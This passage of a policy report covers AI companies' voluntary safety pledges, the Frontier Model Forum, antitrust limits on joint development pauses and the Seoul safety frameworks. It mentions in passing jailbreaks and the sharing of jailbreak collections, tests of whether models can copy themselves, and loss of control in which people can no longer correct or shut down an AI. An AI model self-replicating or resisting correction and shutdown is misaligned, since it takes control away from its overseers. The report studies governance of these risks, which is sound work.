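Only one of the eight commitments, the promise on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies may have good reasons not to publish details of their security, because these could help a thief.

Some companies gave more detail when the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the signers in December 2024 for a statement on their progress. Inflection, which Wang and colleagues had given zero for weight security, replied that it encrypted its weights and let only staff who had passed additional background checks handle them. Amazon, which had received no point for external red-teaming, replied that other companies had helped it develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Google addressed all eight promises in turn. Under weight security, it described its general security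 framework and a new industry coalition, but did not mention the insider threat detection programme that the commitment specifically required.

These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed them, but they can still be revealing when they are unflattering. For example, Inflection promised external testing in July 2023, and eighteen months later it told the Brennan Center that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams".

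Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Silence is a less convincing excuse here, because a company that wants outsiders to look for flaws has to tell them about the reward.

The scoring could also be too generous. Half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images, so they automatically passed the four questions on watermarking, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. Inflection got full marks on those questions but told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. Yes-or-no questions also do not measure how much a programme covers. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, told Transformer that Microsoft's bounty programme excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, but Microsoft later received full marks for its bounties.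 Stein-Perlman also said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, as the commitments required. Meta replied that it did not test for that specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign of the same ability.

The scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored only signers, and only at one date, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care over a decade. Anthropic was already doing many of the things it promised, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not tell what the commitments had contributed, according to the Benton Institute's summary,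 *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing such commitments, stating what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

### What became of the promises

Biden's October 2023 executive order built on the voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By July 2024, federal agencies had drafted guidelines for developers on testing whether people could misuse their models, and the Department of Energy had expanded its facilities for evaluating AI.

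President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics on his side had argued that its reporting requirements were too burdensome and forced companies to reveal trade secrets. The companies' promises did not depend on the order, so they remained in place after it was revoked. But the White House had never set up a way to monitor them, and under Trump nobody in government had a reason to create one.

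That March the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website without announcing it. Anthropic did not at first respond to a request for comment. All Global News reports that, hours after the story appeared, Anthropic told TechCrunch it remained committed to them and would add a section to its site showing how its work matched them. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also said the company still intended to honour the commitments. Several other AI companies had said after the November 2024 election that their commitments had not changed.

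By July 2026, newer pledges had taken over much of the role of the White House commitments. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments links its work on testing, cybersecurity and public reporting to a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and to promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those sections do not cite the White House commitments. The omission falls well short of a withdrawal, but it makes it harder to hold Anthropic to what it promised in 2023.

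It is unclear from the text whether the promises are still in force, and nobody is responsible for deciding. The companies said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety. A company could argue that such state laws have replaced some of the eight promises, but it would be harder to argue that they have replaced all of them.

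### Did the pledges lead to law or delay it?

The administration presented the commitments as temporary. The July text called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a "bridge to government action". Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, because companies could act on them faster than Congress could pass a law and policymakers could see how prototypes of possible rules worked in practice. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president for public policy at Amazon, said they had served as a foundation for work with governments around the world.

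The suspicion that the commitments delayed legislation starts from the companies' motives. Calls for regulation were growing in 2023, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* says this gave companies "ample incentive" to accept voluntary terms. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Facebook employee, told a Senate hearing that the commitments were positive but not enough. He recalled that Facebook voluntarily cut back on viral videos in 2018 and lost the audience to TikTok. Facebook and Instagram were later trying to win it back with the same kind of video. His story is a real case of the lone pacer's payoff of 0 in the pace-or-race example. It is good evidence that restraint by one company rarely lasts, but it does not show that pledges delay legislation.

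Nobody can know what Congress would have done if the companies had refused to sign. The pledges did not delay the executive order, since the administration announced on the day of the first signing that it was already writing one. They may have helped by giving officials a list of measures that the main companies had already accepted. But a president can revoke an executive order at any time, and this one lasted about fifteen months. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Congress had passed no law requiring them by September 2026, when six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges.

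## The Frontier Model Forum and what competition law allows rivals to agree

AI companies also coordinate through permanent bodies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practice and inform the public. The founders gave half its board seats to people from outside the companies, and universities, charities and campaign groups came to outnumber businesses among its members.

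The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Partnership was never likely to support one, because its corporate members included sellers of the technology. It could bring companies and critics together, but companies could ignore the critics without consequence.

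### A forum for companies only

The Frontier Model Forum has no seats for critics. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023. Its goals included safety research, independent evaluations and shared best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead still listed the same six members, without Musk's xAI, in a November 2025 paper on antitrust law, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

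Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board, and its executive director is Chris Meserole. The members fund the Forum and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the membership rules, must commit money and staff time for at least three years. In October 2023, the Forum also started an AI Safety Fund to support outside researchers, with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists.

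Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is technical guidance. In early 2025 it published a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Another brief covered how to report tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. By 2026 the Forum had workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks.

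The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that members may tell each other about flaws such as jailbreaks, about people trying to steal or tamper with models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement came twenty months after the Forum's launch, and the Forum spent about a year of that time working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections.

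The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members shared anything or whether a warning ever changed a release. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

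Members may also have a commercial reason to cooperate. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes developers working together against unauthorised distillation, which can give a smaller model 80% to 90% of a frontier model's performance with much less computing power. Preventing this may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it also protects the developers from cheaper competitors. The two motives are hard to separate, both here and whenever AI companies ask for permission to cooperate.

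The Forum appears never to have proposed a limit on the pace of development. None of its workstreams concerns pace, and the information-sharing agreement does not cover training schedules or release dates. The closest it comes is requiring that members' safety reviews be able to delay or suspend a deployment, a condition a company can meet without ever delaying anything. The Forum's work on thresholds could help with a conditional slowdown, since developers would need to agree on which test results should trigger one. But each member still decides what to do when its own model crosses a threshold.

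### A standards body without a regulator behind it

In September 2026, three of the Forum's founders started planning a stronger organisation. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

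Its planners want to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and specify what developers must do to keep their earlier voluntary commitments. 李 describes these plans in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre. The group did not expect the authority to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, though stronger models from them might fall under its standards later. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

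*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plan is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The comparison makes the AI proposal look stronger than it is. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Stan reports that the AI companies initially wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without an agency behind it, the new authority would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than the nuclear industry's institute.

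Government supervision also affects what rivals can legally agree to. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions that stock exchange members charged, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over them. AI companies have no comparable supervisor, so ordinary competition law applies to their agreements.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

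Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts therefore decide whether there was an agreement and whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

A company acting alone does not violate section 1, even if it withdraws a product or halts its research. Competitors can also legally copy each other's behaviour, as long as they have not agreed to do so. An agreement does not have to be in writing, however, and a court can infer one from meetings, messages and conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone.

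If there was an agreement, the court has to decide how closely to examine it. Courts treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. If the only three bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, they cannot defend the agreement by showing that people there eat too much bread. Courts take this shortcut because such agreements almost always harm customers, and examining each one would cost a lot for little benefit.

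Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a new or better product. The challenger may then show that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. If the challenger can't show this, the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

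Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason even to restrictions on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn limits on televised American college football games, because teams must agree on rules and schedules to have any games to sell. After examining the limits, the Court found them illegal.

### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to a developer defending a joint pause in court on the ground that it prevents a catastrophe. The engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price for projects, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

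The Court based its decision on the limits of judges' authority, not on indifference to collapsing bridges. Congress had already decided that competition generally serves the public, and under the rule of reason, judges may ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition. They may not decide that competition itself is bad for a particular industry. Anyone who thinks it is can ask Congress to change the law.

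AI developers could argue that their case is different because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought or used the product. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that this might make a court more sympathetic to a pause triggered by independent tests. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since many people who cross a bridge had no part in choosing its designer. The AI developers' argument would therefore have to rest mainly on the size of the danger. Herbert Hovenkamp allows in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, published in his antitrust newsletter The Monopoly Problem (2026), that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' usual hostility to agreements that restrain innovation, but he still considers such an agreement unlikely to work.

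One precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled by agreeing not to do so. Pollution controls would have made cars safer, while a pause in AI would delay innovation that may make AI more dangerous. The law does not clearly distinguish between the two situations, and judges would find it awkward to decide which inventions the public is better off without.

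### How a court would treat a joint pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies organise the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that failed. The other developers would then pause work on similar models, and everyone would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this, and Felstead assessed the legal position of each.

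| Arrangement | Agreement between rivals | Probable legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | None | Little risk |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Explicit | High risk of automatic illegality |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Indirect | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
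| A law requires them to pause | None needed | Lawful |

A contract to pause carries the most legal risk because the companies would be agreeing to supply less. They could argue that they are only postponing research, but customers would still have to wait longer for next year's model. The auditor helps if its tests are objective and it has no discretion, but the main problem remains that one company's failed test would take another company's product off the market.

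Competitors can also break the law without speaking to each other. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books, although Apple had a separate contract with each publisher. A company head who mediates by going from one developer to the next, assuring each that the others will pause, may likewise become part of an illegal agreement. A plaintiff's lawyer could present that reassurance, which helps in the pace-or-race example, as evidence of a conspiracy.

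Felstead also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating. These features also help to prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding is harder to attack in court, but developers have less reason to trust it.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Even a friendly administration in Washington could not stop customers from suing the companies, and those who won could recover three times their losses.

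### Threat information and common tests

Competition law restricts the cooperation that the Frontier Model Forum already supports much less. If one developer warns another about a jailbreak, neither has to sell less or charge more, and the warning can strengthen competition by helping both offer safer models. The US government has long encouraged this kind of exchange in cybersecurity. The Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement in 2014 to reassure companies about the antitrust risk, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences.

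The risk rises when the information concerns future business decisions. Competitors who know each other's prices or release dates can hold back without explicitly agreeing to. But a developer deciding whether to slow down would find a rival's release date very useful. The Forum's agreement therefore covers information that helps developers make their models safer, but leaves out much of what they would need to trust each other to slow down.

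Companies can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Felstead points out that a test of a released model comes too late to inform the decision to release it. Access to unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but might also reveal a competitor's plans.

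Common standards can go further. Hovenkamp notes that about 600 private bodies set standards in the United States, for products from electrical equipment to building materials. Courts judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason and usually approve it. In *Eliason*, an appeals court upheld a private organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators, saying that a company challenging them had to show discrimination or plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable conduct. According to Hovenkamp, members of such a body may even agree not to use or deploy a product it has identified as unsafe.

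AI developers could agree not to release any model until it passes certain safety tests, which is a more promising route than simply promising to slow down. Releases might then take longer because meeting that standard takes time. But a standard for finished products would do little about risks that arise inside a company during training, and a standard that capped training would look more like an output restriction.

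Companies can abuse standards too. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards vote to keep out plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors helped persuade an engineers' society to declare a rival's valve unsafe. Both cases ended in antitrust liability. The planned AI authority would face similar suspicion if three companies that mostly sell closed models wrote standards that open models could not meet, especially if the developers of open models had no vote.

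### Is the legal risk overstated?

For most safety work, the legal risk is probably overstated. Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and shared research would probably survive a legal challenge. Federal agencies also have limited staff, and suing companies for warning each other about biological weapons would be an odd use of their time. Companies can also reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for its opinion of a specific plan, but Felstead knew of no frontier developer that had done so by November 2025.

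He thinks the uncertainty still discourages cooperation, because a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a long case, even one the company might win. Anthropic asked the government for clearer rules in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) again called for clearer frameworks and protections, more than a year after the members had signed their agreement. These complaints deserve some skepticism, since a company that does not want to cooperate can blame antitrust law. But the lawyers' caution seems justified for a binding pause among competitors, which resembles the agreements that courts condemn automatically.

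### Four ways to permit cooperation

Agency guidance would be the quickest option. From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally leave alone. A collaboration qualified if its members together held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. An agreement among the leading AI developers would probably have failed both tests. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and Felstead reported that month that several respondents had asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies could use new guidance to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but the guidance would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

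A business review letter is more specific because it responds to a plan that companies describe to the Justice Department. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favourable letter only describes the department's present intentions. Felstead suspects that developers have not requested a letter because, if the department declined to answer, they would have drawn attention to their plan and gained nothing.

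Congress could provide firmer protection by passing an exemption. Under existing law, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to actual losses if the participants notify the government. The law excludes agreements that restrict how products are marketed or distributed, so it probably does not cover a pause. Felstead suggests extending the law to pauses that are limited in time, open to review and tied to specific dangers. The Law Reform Institute drafted a different bill in 2025 that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, but would still let the government seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct.

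The government can also sponsor an agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A signing ceremony at the White House does not provide this protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that their scheme to prop up gasoline prices was legal because officials had known about it and encouraged it.

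None of these remedies is known to have taken effect for a coordinated AI slowdown by early December 2026. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would cover only the sharing of threat information, so passing it would not make a joint pause legal. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow one, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers to competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

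That criticism has a sound economic basis. A pause would let leading developers keep selling their current models while spending less on the next ones, so it could be profitable even if the danger turned out to be small. Hovenkamp argues that competitors cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation because they will choose the most profitable amount, which is almost certainly much less. Even if safety advocates were content with less innovation, a cartel would slow the work that was profitable to slow, which might not be the most dangerous work. It might also cut safety research.

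An exemption with a specific trigger, an end date and a government supervisor would reduce this danger. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism of this kind and opposes a general exemption. A law requiring the slowdown would be legally simpler, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Developers can lobby Congress together for such a law, even where agreeing to the same terms among themselves would be legally risky, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

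### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on how they were handling dangerous knowledge. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) called the statement rare.

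The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

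They did not agree to pause their cryptography research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also did not promise to delay a model or train one more slowly. The statement does not say who may see the findings or how long the restrictions will last, and it names no outside body to check them. The promise to move to new standards is the only one with a deadline.

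Two rivals could make these promises with little apparent risk under competition law, since customers have no right to expect instructions for an attack. The promises would also do little harm to either company's competitive position, because neither has to give up a lead. But they don't bind other developers, so another company that found the same weaknesses could still publish them.

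## Company pledges at government summits: Seoul 2024 and Paris 2026

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, obliged them to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous. Neither the White House commitments nor the Frontier Model Forum had required this. The summit was the second in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

At the first summit, at Bletchley, four major AI developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This gave governments a reason to want more definite pledges.

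### A promise to stop

The British and South Korean governments announced the new commitments on May 21 with sixteen signers, and four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed, as did xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. The twenty signers include three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

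Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists what a framework must cover. The company must assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. It must also explain which safeguards will keep its models below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one anyway. The signers promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

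Suppose a company sets a threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and its testers find that a new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse, adds filters and secures the weights, and the testers try again. If they still get usable instructions, the company has to shelve the model, even if a rival is about to release one just like it.

This promise directly concerns pace. Companies should find this kind of promise the hardest to keep, because it requires each company to stop even if the others continue, and so to accept the lone pacer's payoff of 0 in the pace-or-race example.

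The signers kept some discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed one. The companies may also let their approaches to all eight commitments "evolve", including the promise to stop, if they publish their reasons.

Common thresholds would have helped, since every developer would then have had to stop at the same point. On the last day in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds and to aim for proposals before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. China was not one of the 27. But the hosts in Paris had other priorities. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while companies presented their safety frameworks off-site, in hotels around the city, as the British defence think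 tank RUSI recounts in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

### Who published a framework

The Seoul commitments required companies to produce a specific document by a set date, so outsiders could easily see which ones had not. The table follows the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company published | First sixteen signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
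| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework. Anthropic had done so in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published the final version in August. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

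*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. None of the three Chinese signers had published a framework. But the French company Mistral and the American company Inflection had not either, so nationality explains only part of the pattern. The companies that train the most capable American models all published something.

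A published framework could still fall short of what the company had promised. The Midas Project (2025) checked the first sixteen signers about a week after the deadline and found that most had failed on at least one component of the pledge. It named Mistral among them, along with Meta and xAI, which had both published documents.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses all twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. They gave firm wording such as "we will" a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

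Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could have promised much more by copying provisions from the others.

The frameworks were especially weak on the points that matter for a promise to stop. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Most also hedged on pausing, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left the final decision to their own executives. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". According to the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether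 a model has breached a threshold, but an outsider would struggle to do so with thresholds this vague.

Companies also scored poorly on safeguards against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The median score was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. They did better at explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

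The low scores partly reflect the method. Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. A company can also score well on promises it does not keep. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

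### How the frameworks changed

xAI's revision is the most troubling because of its timing. The February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August it published the final framework without them. A draft is not a commitment, and a capable model can stay within the Seoul promise if its safeguards are good enough. Even so, the thresholds would have allowed outsiders to ask whether they were. xAI also weakened its wording elsewhere. In February it had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and in August it wrote "we may notify".

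Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer when it moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0 in 2025. For the threshold on AI that speeds up AI research, the older version gave the example of doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

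In an early version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. It later gave up this broader search. When Stelling and colleagues scored a later version, neither OpenAI nor any other company got more than 10% for looking for risks it had not already named.

Anthropic's change affected the central part of the Seoul promise. The company had called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4.

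Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without clear justification, whereas Anthropic explained its reasoning at length. By publishing its reasons, Anthropic followed the procedure the Seoul signers had agreed on for changing their approaches. The change itself is harder to defend, because the signers had promised to stop in the extreme case whether or not anyone else did, and a company that will not pause alone has taken back much of that promise.

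Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, praised Anthropic's plans for third-party audits but told it to reverse part of version 3.0. It concluded that the five frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

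### When restraint depends on rivals

Several of the five companies' frameworks make safety requirements depend partly on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to count in favour of releasing a model. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that matched a dangerous one already on the market would not meet it. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 left open using weaker safeguards if rivals had no equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

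The companies have a serious argument for this. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company protects almost nobody by withholding its own, and it loses customers to a less careful competitor. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

Critics reply that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, because each company measures itself against the others. Suppose two developers each allow a new model to add at most 10% to the danger that existing models already pose. They take turns releasing models, and each release raises the baseline for the next. If every release adds the full 10%, the danger more than doubles after eight releases, though neither company has broken its rule.

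Under these frameworks, each company judges for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to excuse it from its commitments, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that they are. A condition about rivals can still be reasonable. A coordinated slowdown depends on one too, but the companies agree on it and ideally let someone else check it.

### From promise to legal duty

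State legislators have since made publication compulsory for the largest developers, though Congress could override their laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required these developers to publish frameworks that also cover how they use their models internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

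New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. That would do little to deter a company that expected to gain a lead by skipping a safeguard.

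Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law with this requirement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which start in 2028, would fill a gap, since seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored made no provision even for an internal audit of how they manage AI risk. Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

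These laws make it much harder for a large developer to publish nothing, as Mistral and Inflection did. They do less to strengthen the promise to stop. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace firm promises with statements of what it "may" do, which are difficult to break. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its voluntary policy instead because the policy was more comprehensive. If other companies also write separate compliance frameworks, the documents with legal force may promise less than the voluntary ones.

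### The Paris Call

Macron returned to the subject on November 9, 2026, this time with safety in the title. About 50 people met at the Élysée Palace or joined by video on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron had a stake of his own, since France was courting AI investment and is home to Mistral.

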